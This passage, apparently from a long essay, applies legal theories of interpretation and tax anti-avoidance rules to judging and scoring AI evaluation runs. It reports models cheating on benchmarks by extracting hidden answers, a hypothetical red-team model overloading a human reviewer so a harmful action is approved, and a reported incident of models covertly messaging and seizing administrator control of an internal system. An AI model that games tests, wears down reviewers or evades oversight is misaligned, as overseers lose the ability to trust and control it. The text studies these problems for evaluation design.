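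The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller argued in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that even a rule's core cases depend on its purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park should keep it out. A noisy car is an easy case, he argued, only because the rule must exclude it whether the aim is quiet or safety. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train, dozes off sitting upright. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Although only the first man slept, the law was meant to stop what the second was doing.

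The ban on altering any log file, discussed earlier, is over-inclusive in the same way as the park rule. Its purpose is to protect the transcript, so a purposive reader would not apply it to the log that feeds the monitor. But if the red team followed the ban literally and never touched that log, a generous reading after the run is too late to add the attacks they left out. Purposive interpretation can close a loophole after the run, but it can correct an over-inclusive ban only if the red team knows beforehand that the evaluator will read the ban that way.

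Also in 1958, Henry Hart (a different Hart) and Albert Sacks circulated teaching materials at Harvard called *The Legal Process*, which set out a method for interpreting statutes by their purpose. The judge should assume that reasonable people made the statute in pursuit of reasonable aims, decide which aim to attribute to it, and choose the meaning that best serves that aim from those the words allow. The attributed aim need not be one the legislators had in mind. Schauer also distinguishes a statute's purpose from its legislators' intentions when explaining Fuller's view.

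In *Purposive Interpretation in Law* (2005), Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, considers both a text's subjective purpose, which is what its author wanted to achieve, and its objective purpose, which is what a text of that kind should achieve in its legal system. Barak gives the author's wishes more weight in a will than in a constitution. By analogy, the author's wishes should count for more in a protocol that one evaluator wrote for a single test than in one that many laboratories share.

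People without legal training use both wording and purpose to interpret rules, but the balance varies. In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020), moral purposes influenced how participants read a rule when they were encouraged to judge spontaneously, but participants kept closer to the text under conditions that favoured analysis. A reviewer who hurries through a queue of transcripts may therefore weigh wording and purpose differently from one who has an afternoon for each transcript.

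### The textualist case

Textualists hold that a judge should apply the meaning that the words, read in context, would have had for an ordinary reader when the law was passed. Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court until 2016, and the legal scholar John Manning are among the best-known defenders of textualism. In *Hart/Scalia vs. Fuller/Breyer*, Daly sees similarities between the old argument between Hart and Fuller and a disagreement Scalia had with Justice Stephen Breyer over greenhouse gas regulation.

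Textualists complain that laws rarely have a single purpose, and the same is true of a protocol's clauses. A ban on network access may be meant to keep the model from looking up a solution, to protect outsiders, and to imitate a deployment that has no network connection. Downloading a harmless software tool is compatible with the first two purposes but defeats the third.

A judge can also describe the same purpose narrowly or broadly. The ban on network use might exist to stop the model from finding the published answer, to make it rely on its own skill, or to produce a valid measurement. Under the narrowest description, almost any other use of the network is acceptable, while the broadest would let the evaluator throw out any result that seemed odd. Scalia and Bryan Garner argue in *Reading Law* (2012) that this freedom makes purpose easy to manipulate.

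Manning argues that legislators often pursue an aim only partway because they had to compromise to get enough votes. A judge who extends the law to cover its whole apparent purpose therefore gives one side what it failed to win. Suppose a developer wanted to allow three attempts per task, the red team wanted twenty, and they settled on five. A reviewer who permits a sixth attempt because the test exists to find weaknesses changes their agreement in the red team's favor.

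This objection is weak against a protocol that an evaluator wrote alone. It is much stronger when testers negotiated the plan with the developer, which the interview study *Organization Matters* found they often do. The problem of generality affects both kinds of protocol, and may be worse than in legislation, because protocols seldom come with committee reports or recorded debates that show what a clause was for.

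Textualists also face difficulties. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a survey of research on language about language, reports that scholars dispute whether the principles judges use to find ordinary meaning are neutral. Many words in a protocol also lack a useful ordinary meaning. For example, the ordinary meaning of "attempt" doesn't settle whether sending a message to a private copy of the monitor counts as one.

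### How tax law uses purpose

Tax authorities have relied on the purpose of tax rules for nearly a century to defeat the creative compliance that McBarnet described. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor. If her company had handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she had a new company set up on 18 September. Three days later her old company transferred the shares to it, and on 24 September the new company dissolved and passed them to her, having done no other business. She sold the shares for $133,333.33, deducted part of the original cost, and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, on which she owed much less.

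American law let shareholders receive shares without immediate tax in a corporate "reorganization". The definition covered a transfer of assets to a company that the transferor or its shareholders then controlled. Gregory's steps fitted that definition, but she lost in the US Supreme Court in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). The judges accepted that people may reduce their taxes by lawful means, set aside her wish to avoid tax, and asked whether the transaction itself "was the thing which the statute intended". They held that it was not, because nobody had reorganised any business. The judges also relied on another clause, which required "a plan of reorganization", so a textualist could accept at least part of their reasoning.

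Courts later developed several doctrines that deny tax benefits even when a transaction meets a statute's literal requirements, as the Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* describes. Congress added one of them, the economic substance doctrine, to the tax code in the *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010* (2010), which says a transaction has economic substance "only if" it passes a two-part test. According to The Tax Adviser, the transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it apart from that tax. A taxpayer who fails the test owes a penalty of 20 per cent of the underpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the transaction was not disclosed. Tax Controversy 360's *IRS Changes Position on Approval for Assertion of Codified Economic Substance Doctrine* (2022) notes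 that this is a strict-liability penalty, so good faith is no defence, and that Congress expected officials to use the doctrine sparingly.

Britain's *General anti-abuse rule*, part of the Finance Act 2013, gives the taxpayer more protection. It applies only if it would be reasonable to conclude from the circumstances that a main purpose of the arrangements was to obtain a tax advantage. The arrangements must also be "abusive", meaning that nobody could reasonably regard them as a reasonable course of action. Relevant circumstances include whether the results fit the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

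Lawyers call this the "double reasonableness" test. *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020), from the British tax authority, HMRC, explains that some people would regard certain arrangements as reasonable while others would not. Officials who object to an arrangement must show that the opposing view is itself unreasonable. They must also obtain an independent panel's opinion before making a final decision to apply the rule. It counts in the taxpayer's favour if the arrangements followed an established practice that HMRC had accepted.

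The fine-wine bonuses would probably fail this test today. The rule has covered national insurance since 2014, and buying wine for staff to turn into cash is a contrived step that is attractive only because of a gap in the law. But contrived steps are not always abusive. HMRC gives the example of "bear traps", where a taxpayer takes such steps to avoid being taxed on more than their real economic gain. A red-team model might likewise use an odd workaround because the test environment is broken, without gaining any unfair advantage.

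General rules of this kind seem to deter tax avoidance. *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) compared changes in avoidance at firms affected when countries enacted or strengthened such rules with changes at other firms. Avoidance fell by a statistically and economically significant amount, especially among firms that had previously avoided more tax. The effect of the rule itself is hard to isolate because a government that passes one may also tighten enforcement in other ways.

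*The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) has the same problem. It reports less avoidance among 517 Chinese firms after China introduced its rule on 1 January 2008, but China also cut its standard corporate tax rate from 33 to 25 per cent that day, which made avoidance less rewarding.

Cowx and Kerr also found a stronger effect in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. An evaluator could copy this by requiring the red team to justify any unusual route, and the red team would probably exploit fewer loopholes. But it would then have a reason to stay with familiar attacks, and a control evaluation depends on unfamiliar ones. The British arrangement, in which the tax authority has to prove abuse, therefore suits a control evaluation better, even if it deters less abuse.

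### Invalid results and blame

Like the reasoning in *Gregory*, CAISI's intent-based definition of cheating disregards the state of mind of the party under scrutiny. The background page on the NIST site bases this on external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the test. A score earned by copying a published repair is weak evidence of how the model would perform on new software, even if the model sincerely thought copying was allowed.

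Whether the model is to blame is a separate question from whether a result is valid. CAISI considers a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions important for real-world use, but does not try to measure it when deciding validity. An evaluator can discard a run without blaming anyone. But publishing a model's "cheating rate", retraining the model or dropping a contractor is more like imposing a penalty, and the tested party can fairly complain if nobody told it what the limits were.

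American criminal law recognises that complaint. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains that courts can strike down a law as void for vagueness if it is too unclear to guide behaviour or prevent arbitrary enforcement. An evaluator could follow both traditions by using purpose to decide whether a result is valid and requiring a clear prior warning before blaming anyone. The strict-liability penalty in American tax law combines the questions of validity and fault, as does a published table that labels every unintended solution "cheating" and leaves readers to assume bad faith.

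Some models may be able to recognise a clause's purpose without a warning. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), the system instructions gave models one goal, and a user then made an ambiguous request that conflicted with it. The models misread the request in a way that suited the system instructions. To exploit a loophole deliberately, an agent must work out what the other party wants, notice that this conflicts with its own goal, and see that the wording allows another reading. But a model could choose the same reading simply because it prioritises its system instructions, so the result is weak evidence of bad faith.

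### A route that the protocol never mentions

Suppose a control evaluation tests the safeguards around a coding assistant. One model monitors the assistant and flags suspicious actions, and a human reviewer approves or rejects each flagged action. A red-team model playing the assistant has to complete a harmful side task without being stopped. The protocol bans network access and changes to the transcript but has no rules about the reviewer. The red-team model triggers so many alerts with harmless actions that the reviewer starts approving them at a glance. When the monitor flags the harmful action, the reviewer approves that too.

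| Reading | Deciding question | Does the success count? |
|---|---|---|
| Text, if the protocol lists only what is banned | Did the red team break a listed ban? | Yes |
| Text, if the protocol lists everything that is permitted | Is overloading the reviewer on the list? | No |
| Drafter's intent | Did the monitor miss the harmful action? | No |
| Purpose of the test | Would the same route work in the real deployment? | Yes, if reviewers there would be equally stretched |

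A textualist reading depends on what the drafter meant by leaving an action out. If the protocol lists bans, a textualist would let the success stand, because a reader has no authority to add a ban that the drafter left out. If the protocol instead has a closed list of permitted actions, any action not on the list is forbidden, so the success wouldn't count.

The drafter's intent supports the opposite reading from the list of bans. When asked about the case, the drafter remembers wanting to measure the monitor and including the reviewer only to complete the set-up. By this account, the part the drafter cared about worked, because the monitor flagged the harmful action. The recollection may be accurate, but the drafter gives it after learning that the safeguards failed, and a drafter who works for the developer has an interest in remembering it that way.

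An evaluator can look for the purpose in the clause on how the result will be used. If the result will inform a decision to release the assistant, the purpose is to learn whether the monitor and the reviewer together stop harmful actions. They did not, so the red team's success counts as a finding. It would not count if a single contractor had stood in for the ten reviewers planned for the deployment, because the red team would then have exploited the staffing of the test. The textualists' worry about generality applies here because "testing the monitor" and "testing the deployment" are both plausible descriptions of the purpose, and they give opposite answers. Without the clause on use, a reviewer could pick whichever description suited the result.

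CAISI's phrase "the evaluator's intent" could refer to the purpose of the test or to what the drafter remembers intending. CAISI uses the phrase because a result should hold outside the test, and that reason fits the first reading better.

The British test can be used to resolve any remaining doubt. The evaluator would discard the success only if nobody could reasonably regard overloading the reviewer as a fair attack on these safeguards. Many people could reasonably see it as fair, since a real deployment also depends on reviewers with limited attention. This approach will sometimes count a success that owed too much to the evaluation's set-up, making the safeguards look weaker than they are. In a control evaluation, that is usually the less dangerous mistake. In a benchmark that ranks models by skill, the same leniency would inflate scores, so CAISI has good reason to be stricter there.

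Whichever reading the evaluator adopts, the red team did nothing blameworthy. It had no warning that the reviewer was off limits.

### AI judges as interpreters

A model that judges the runs also has to interpret the protocol. Research on how models interpret rules is part of what *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. The experiments so far have tested rules for ordinary conversations or everyday life, but not control evaluation protocols.

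*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) found, in five experiments covering 13 models, that both the wording and the purpose of a rule affected models' judgements, much as they did people's. The models read short stories about four rules, including the ban on vehicles in the park and a restaurant's ban on dogs, which was meant to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A well-behaved guide dog breaks only the wording of the restaurant's rule, while a squawking parrot defeats only its purpose. Some of the stories were written after the first group of models had finished training, so those models could not have memorised the answers to them.

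When wording and purpose conflicted, however, models differed widely in how they weighted the two. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus labelled the rule broken in 89 to 98 per cent of cases that violated only its wording and 18 to 24 per cent of those that violated only its purpose. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 54 to 70 per cent and 46 to 49 per cent. These models are old, but an evaluator who picks a model as judge may still be choosing a theory of interpretation without knowing it. Repeated answers from one model also varied less than answers from different people, so several copies of a judge are a poor substitute for a varied panel.

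He and colleagues tested whether telling AI judges how to interpret a rule would make them agree more. They adapted 56 rules from Claude's published constitution, a set of principles Anthropic uses in training, and asked five open models whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For the five most disputed rules, the researchers then gave all the judges the same interpretive strategy, chosen from 12. One strategy was narrow, like textualism, one was broad, like purposivism, and the other ten came from traditional canons of interpretation, such as reading a provision in light of the whole text.

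Judges disagreed most, or nearly the most, when they had no strategy, so specifying one generally helped. The benefit depended on the rule, and only a few strategies reduced disagreement over "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Without a strategy, all five models tended to read rules broadly. That seems at odds with Claude 3 Opus's tendency to follow a rule's wording, but "no dogs" is much more concrete than a rule about humanity's benefit.

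In a second experiment, He and colleagues had a model rewrite five disputed rules until 12 interpretations of each largely agreed. They measured disagreement as entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of interpreters who give each answer. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees. The five original rules had average scores between 0.265 and 0.413, and the selected revisions scored between 0.016 and 0.096.

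The revisions increased agreement partly by changing what one rule required. The original required a model to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revision required it not to promote or condone them, which a response can satisfy by never raising the subject. Most human annotators saw no substantial shift in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a revised rule matches what the rulemaker intended. In Diver's terms, the revisions made the rules more transparent but not necessarily more congruent. Judges could likewise all agree on a reading of a protocol clause that lets the red team defeat the clause's purpose.

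A judge may also apply a clause differently when it is given the rest of the document. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models, first one at a time and then all together. Depending on the judge, verdicts differed significantly between the two settings for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, and almost all the changes were towards leniency. When given only a rule against regulated advice, for example, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that a response recommending melatonin for a ten-year-old broke it, but it found no violation when given all 57 rules. All six judges also became more lenient about a rule against pursuing goals other than the ones given, and control evaluations need judges to detect similar behaviour.

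Reading a clause in context is normal legal practice, so the lenient verdicts are not necessarily wrong, and the specification has no agreed set of correct answers to check them against. Liao and colleagues also report that the overall verdict conflicted with the separate ones in roughly 10–30 per cent of conversations with two rules and 40–80 per cent with all 57. Part of that rise may come simply from the larger number of checks. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 2 per cent of separate checks, 57 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm in 68 per cent of conversations. Comparing verdicts on individual rules avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that context makes judges more lenient.

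Making the judge go through every rule before giving its overall verdict reduced these conflicts in three models but increased them in two. Training one judge to match its separate verdicts cut them from 71 to 37.5 per cent. The two best revisions of the rules stated which rules took priority and where exceptions applied. They resolved the conflict in 18 and 21 per cent of conversations and created a new one in 4 per cent. A protocol that bans network access and also asks for realistic attacks could state which clause prevails, so that the judge does not have to decide without saying so.

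*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues for combining general principles with particular cases that show how to extend them. Past disputes could supply the cases for an evaluation protocol. The dispute over the overloaded reviewer would be useful if the evaluator recorded both the ruling and the fact that decided it, which was that reviewers in the real deployment would have been just as overloaded. A judge that saw only the ruling might approve the same attack in a test where one contractor was doing the work of ten people.

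## How should a run that broke the rules be scored?

Once a reviewer rules that a successful run broke the protocol, the evaluator must decide how to score it. The evaluator can count the run as a failure, drop it from the results, or count it as a success.

Suppose a model makes 100 runs. It succeeds by permitted means in 40, succeeds by breaking a rule in 30, and fails in the other 30.

| Treatment of the 30 rule-breaking successes | Calculation | Success rate |
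|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Drop | 40 / 70 | 57% |
| Count as successes | 70 / 100 | 70% |

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit by the coding company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark. The auditing model classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Counting those attempts as failures would cut the score by nearly two-thirds.

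### What each treatment assumes

A capability test is usually meant to show what a model can do without cheating. Let q be the share of the 30 rule-breaking runs that the model would have solved without the shortcut. Its success rate without cheating is then (40 + 30q) / 100. Counting the 30 runs as failures assumes that q is 0, and counting them as successes assumes that it is 1. Dropping them assumes that q is about 57 per cent, the success rate in the other 70 runs.

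Both extremes are probably wrong in most tests, since copying in the Dreadnode experiment hid real ability on some challenges but not on others.

Dropping the rule-breaking runs gives an accurate score only if the model cheats about as often on hard tasks as on easy ones. Rogero reports evidence that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck, and that some models that do not cheat on standard tasks do so on harder versions. Suppose that half of the 100 runs were on easy tasks, with 35 honest successes, 5 rule-breaking ones and 10 failures. The other half were on hard tasks, with 5 honest successes, 25 rule-breaking ones and 20 failures. Dropping the rule-breaking runs removes half of the hard runs but only a tenth of the easy ones. The success rate across all the remaining runs is 57 per cent, but averaging the separate rates for easy and hard tasks gives 49 per cent. In the extreme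 case, a model that cheated successfully on every task it could not solve would have no failures left and would score 100 per cent.

An evaluator can estimate q directly by closing the loophole and running the tasks again. Repeating a run until the model doesn't cheat doesn't help much, because the model may be honest mainly when it sees how to solve the task.

Two of the treatments also depend on reviewers finding the cheating. If they miss 5 of the 30 rule-breaking runs, counting the other 25 as failures gives a success rate of 45 per cent, and dropping them gives 60 per cent. Counting every success gives 70 per cent however many cases the reviewers miss. This is the only treatment of the three that a program can apply without anyone judging the runs, but it measures success by any route, including copying the answer.

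### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures AI models by their 50 per cent time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR runs each task six times and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them. A run confirmed as cheating normally counts as a failure.

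For some models, how rule-breaking runs are scored makes little difference. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, a monitoring model flagged 27 of 385 runs, and people confirmed that 14 of them were cheating. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR considered the model low-risk on either estimate.

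In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defined cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

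| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and even the interval for the lowest estimate extends well beyond that. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about a model this capable.

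The estimates are so far apart partly because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, and the three success rates from the invented example all apply to 16-hour tasks, then a rate of 40 per cent gives a time horizon of about 11 hours, 57 per cent gives 21 hours, and 70 per cent gives 37 hours. If the cheating is mostly on long tasks, counting it as success also flattens the curve. With a 70 per cent success rate on 16-hour tasks and odds that fall by only a quarter with each doubling, the horizon is about 123 hours, far longer than any task the evaluator could use to check it.

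Other choices in the analysis matter much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raised models' time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual variation between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. By comparison, the highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 23 times the lowest, although the highest is too uncertain to give a meaningful exact ratio. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and recommends reading them alongside diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

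How cheating is scored also affects how models compare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Comparing the 270-hour figure with the other models' usual scores would be unfair, because METR counted those models' cheating as failure.

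METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable use of the available evidence, but a trend is a poor guide to whether a particular model has departed from it. METR also warned that if future models visibly misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection. In that case, hidden cheating would count as honest success under all three treatments.

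Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Longer tasks should reduce the need to extend the curve beyond the data, but evaluators will still have to decide what to do with runs in which a model cheats.

### When a success counts against the safeguards

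In a control evaluation, a run succeeds when the red team gets past the safeguards. If the 100 runs in the invented example were attacks, the safeguards would have held in 60 per cent of runs if the 30 rule-breaking successes were counted as failures, 43 per cent if they were dropped, and 30 per cent if they were counted as successes. Counting them as failures looks strict in a benchmark, but here it favours the developer most, because each disallowed success makes the safeguards look safer. This argument extrapolates from capability tests, since no published control evaluation appears to have compared the three treatments.

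The same problem can arise in a capability test if the result will be used to rule out danger. Counting cheating as failure prevents a model from rising in a ranking by copying answers, but it could also make a dangerous model look harmless. To guard against this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also calculated the estimate with cheating counted as success and seven faulty tasks removed. The estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. Whatever the type of test, evaluators should therefore decide how to score cheating based on which mistake would do more harm.

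A single ruling can matter a great deal when successful attacks are rare. Suppose a red team succeeds once in 200 runs, by a forbidden route. An evaluator who counts that run as a failure will report that no attack succeeded. If the runs are independent, counting it as a success raises the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate only slightly, from about 1.5 per cent to just over 2.3 per cent. But neither percentage describes the danger well, because an AI system that found the same route in deployment might be able to use it every time. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether the route would exist in deployment.

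### Would the route exist in deployment?

When an attack plainly broke a rule, evaluators can still ask the question that decided the case of the overloaded reviewer, which is whether the same route would work in the real deployment. If it would, the success should count against the safeguards, because it meets Hamin and Edelman's concern that results should hold outside the test.

Suppose reviewers find that 18 of the 30 rule-breaking attacks used routes that would exist in deployment, while the other 12 relied on features of the test environment. The evaluator should then count 58 attacks as successful, rather than the 40 that would remain if all 30 were scored as failures. The other 12 runs don't show whether the red team would have succeeded by another route, so the true rate could be anywhere from 58 to 70 per cent. To narrow that range, the evaluator would have to remove those features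 and repeat the runs.

The July 2026 incident shows why an evaluator who discards a run as a measure of skill may still want to record it as a security finding. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software management system, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It removed the models' access and fixed the weaknesses, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. A score that a model obtained with such help would not be a good measure of its skill at the assigned task. But the models were exploiting a system that OpenAI really used, so their behaviour was strong evidence about OpenAI's safeguards.

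The criterion also applies to rules that limit the red team's resources. If a protocol allows five attempts and the red team succeeds on the ninth, the evaluator should ask whether the real system would have stopped the attacker before then. The success shows little if human reviewers would have shut down the attack after the first alert, but it should count if nobody would have intervened, because the limit then existed only in the test.

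Counting forbidden attacks could encourage a red team to ignore the rules, including those that protect outsiders. The evaluator can reduce this risk by stopping a run as soon as it endangers anyone and penalising a contractor who knowingly breaks a rule, while still keeping any evidence about the safeguards. Discarding that evidence would let the developer benefit from the red team's misconduct, because the weakness would disappear from the results.

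The test of whether a route would exist in deployment is itself a standard, because somebody has to apply it after seeing what the red team did. Suppose a red-team model turns off the monitor using a password that a technician left in a shared folder while building the test. That particular password will not exist in deployment, but another technician may make the same mistake. The answer therefore depends on whether the reviewer describes the route as "using this password" or "using a password that somebody left in a shared folder". If the deployment does not exist yet, the reviewer also has to predict how people will build and run it.

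The developer usually knows most about the planned deployment and has the most to gain from a ruling that the route won't exist there. The evaluator can narrow the dispute by listing beforehand how the test will differ from the deployment. For example, the ruling is much easier if the evaluator has already noted that test passwords are stored in a shared folder but real ones are not. But nobody will notice some of the most important differences until the red team uses them.

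### One figure or several

A single figure is easy to compare with a threshold or with last year's result, but it doesn't show how cheating was treated. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 20 hours. METR's usual estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below that threshold, but the other two estimates are above it. A manager who saw only the usual estimate would not require the safeguards and would have no reason to suspect that the decision depended on the treatment of cheating.

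Reporting all three figures reveals this, but the manager still has to make a decision and is poorly placed to choose between them. The evaluator is better placed, having read the transcripts and seen which tasks the model cheated on. A developer could also quote the figure that suits it and truthfully attribute it to the evaluator's report.

When all the figures lead to the same decision, as they did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the evaluator can give one main figure and mention that the alternatives would not change the conclusion. When the figures fall on different sides of a threshold, the reader needs to know that the test has not settled the question. An evaluator who still has to make a recommendation can explain which other evidence supports it, as METR did.

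An evaluator who reports only one figure should decide how to score rule-breaking runs before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to pick the method that gives the expected answer. Publishing the numbers of honest successes, rule-breaking successes and failures takes almost no extra work and lets readers calculate all three rates themselves. For a control evaluation, the evaluator should also divide the rule-breaking successes into those that would work in deployment, those that would not, and those that reviewers could not classify. A reader deciding whether to release the system can then count the unclassified attacks as successes and check whether the safeguards are still good enough.

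## Should the tested party know how it is scored?

Evaluators also have to decide how much to tell the red team about how forbidden attacks are scored. A team that knows a forbidden attack will still count as a finding has less reason to respect the ban. Official advice on disclosure appears to conflict. CAISI recommends that task prompts set out "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce", but it also suggests adding scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about. Both recommendations concern capability tests. NAAIMES (2026) excludes agent evaluations and red-team tests from its guidance, so it does not resolve how much to disclose in control evaluations.

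### Hidden checks and hidden requirements

CAISI's recommendations are compatible if the evaluator discloses each requirement and hides only the way of checking it. CAISI's example of a hidden check is a held-out test, a unit test that runs the model's program on values not shown to the model. The evaluator still tells the model that the program has to work in general, so hiding the test doesn't penalize an honest solution, but a program that only stores the answers to the visible tests will fail.

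Disclosed rules also have to match the ones the evaluator enforces. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt told models not to look up more information about a vulnerability, but CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. A model that took the prompt literally therefore faced a harder test than one that ignored it. The new prompt allows models to download the source code.

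*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks built around hidden checks of this kind. The visible tests cover individual features, such as whether a database can join two tables or group its results. The hidden tests combine those features in one query, which the written specification already requires. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points on tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with one of more than 25,000 lines. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead.

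Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as gaming, which probably overstates how much gaming occurred. A programmer can honestly try to make two features work together and fail, and weaker models have larger gaps, as one would expect if the gaps came from ordinary mistakes. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that a model cheated, though it is good evidence that the visible score was too high.

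Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, withheld up to ten tests from each of 154 programming problems without telling the agents, and checked suspicious solutions by hand. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, nine solutions from three coding agents passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Four of the nine were honest attempts that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly. Another three used rules of thumb that worked only for some inputs, and just two were clear cheating. The hidden tests also missed three rule-of-thumb solutions, because the problem's tests covered too narrow a range of cases. A model judge that read the solutions was much more effective, and the hidden tests added little to it.

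Secrecy is not always necessary, either. Read-only access to the tests restored the honest performance that Zhong and colleagues had lost by hiding them.

Hidden requirements cause more serious errors. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8 per cent they checked for functions missing from the task description. One test required a function name that the description never gave. OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so these rates do not apply to the whole benchmark. But OpenAI later estimated that about 30 per cent of all tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, some because hidden tests had requirements that nobody could reasonably infer.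 The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test required two.

A hidden requirement also rewards models that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered it from the software's release notes. An equally skilled model that had never seen those notes would probably have failed.

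In a control evaluation, if the scorer counts a file as stolen only when the copy has a particular name, a red team that copies it under another name gets no credit for beating the safeguards.

### Checking only part of the work

Evaluators often can't check everything, so they must either announce what they will check or leave the tested party to guess. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compared this choice to deterring speeding when the police can't watch every road. Whether announcing works better depends on how burdensome it is for people to do what the authority wants.

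Suppose a syllabus has ten topics, the exam covers two, and knowing a tested topic earns 10 points. If the teacher keeps the two tested topics secret, each of the ten has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so learning it earns 2 points on average. The table shows how many topics two students would learn if they weighed the effort against the expected points.

| Cost of learning a topic | Topics secret | Topics announced |
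|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 | 2 |
| 5 points | 0 | 2 |

Secrecy works better for the student who finds learning easy, but announcing the topics at least gets the other student to learn two of them. More generally, if the exam covers m of T topics and each is worth R points, announcing them is better when the effort of learning a topic, measured in points, is between mR/T and R. Below that range the student learns every topic under secrecy, and above it the student learns nothing under either policy.

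The same reasoning applies to a protocol's bans if the tested party cares about passing. Unpredictable spot checks can deter violations of many clauses at once when the clauses are easy to obey. They are weaker against a model that can't solve its task honestly, because obeying the rules means certain failure. In that case, the evaluator may do better to announce a thorough check of the few clauses that matter most.

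Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, likewise found that the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime can include occasional periods of especially heavy surveillance. An evaluator with few human reviewers could have them read every transcript in some batches instead of a few from every batch.

This argument for secrecy weakens as review takes less effort. If model reviewers can check every run for every known kind of cheating, the evaluator gains nothing by hiding which clauses it will check.

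### Keeping the weights secret

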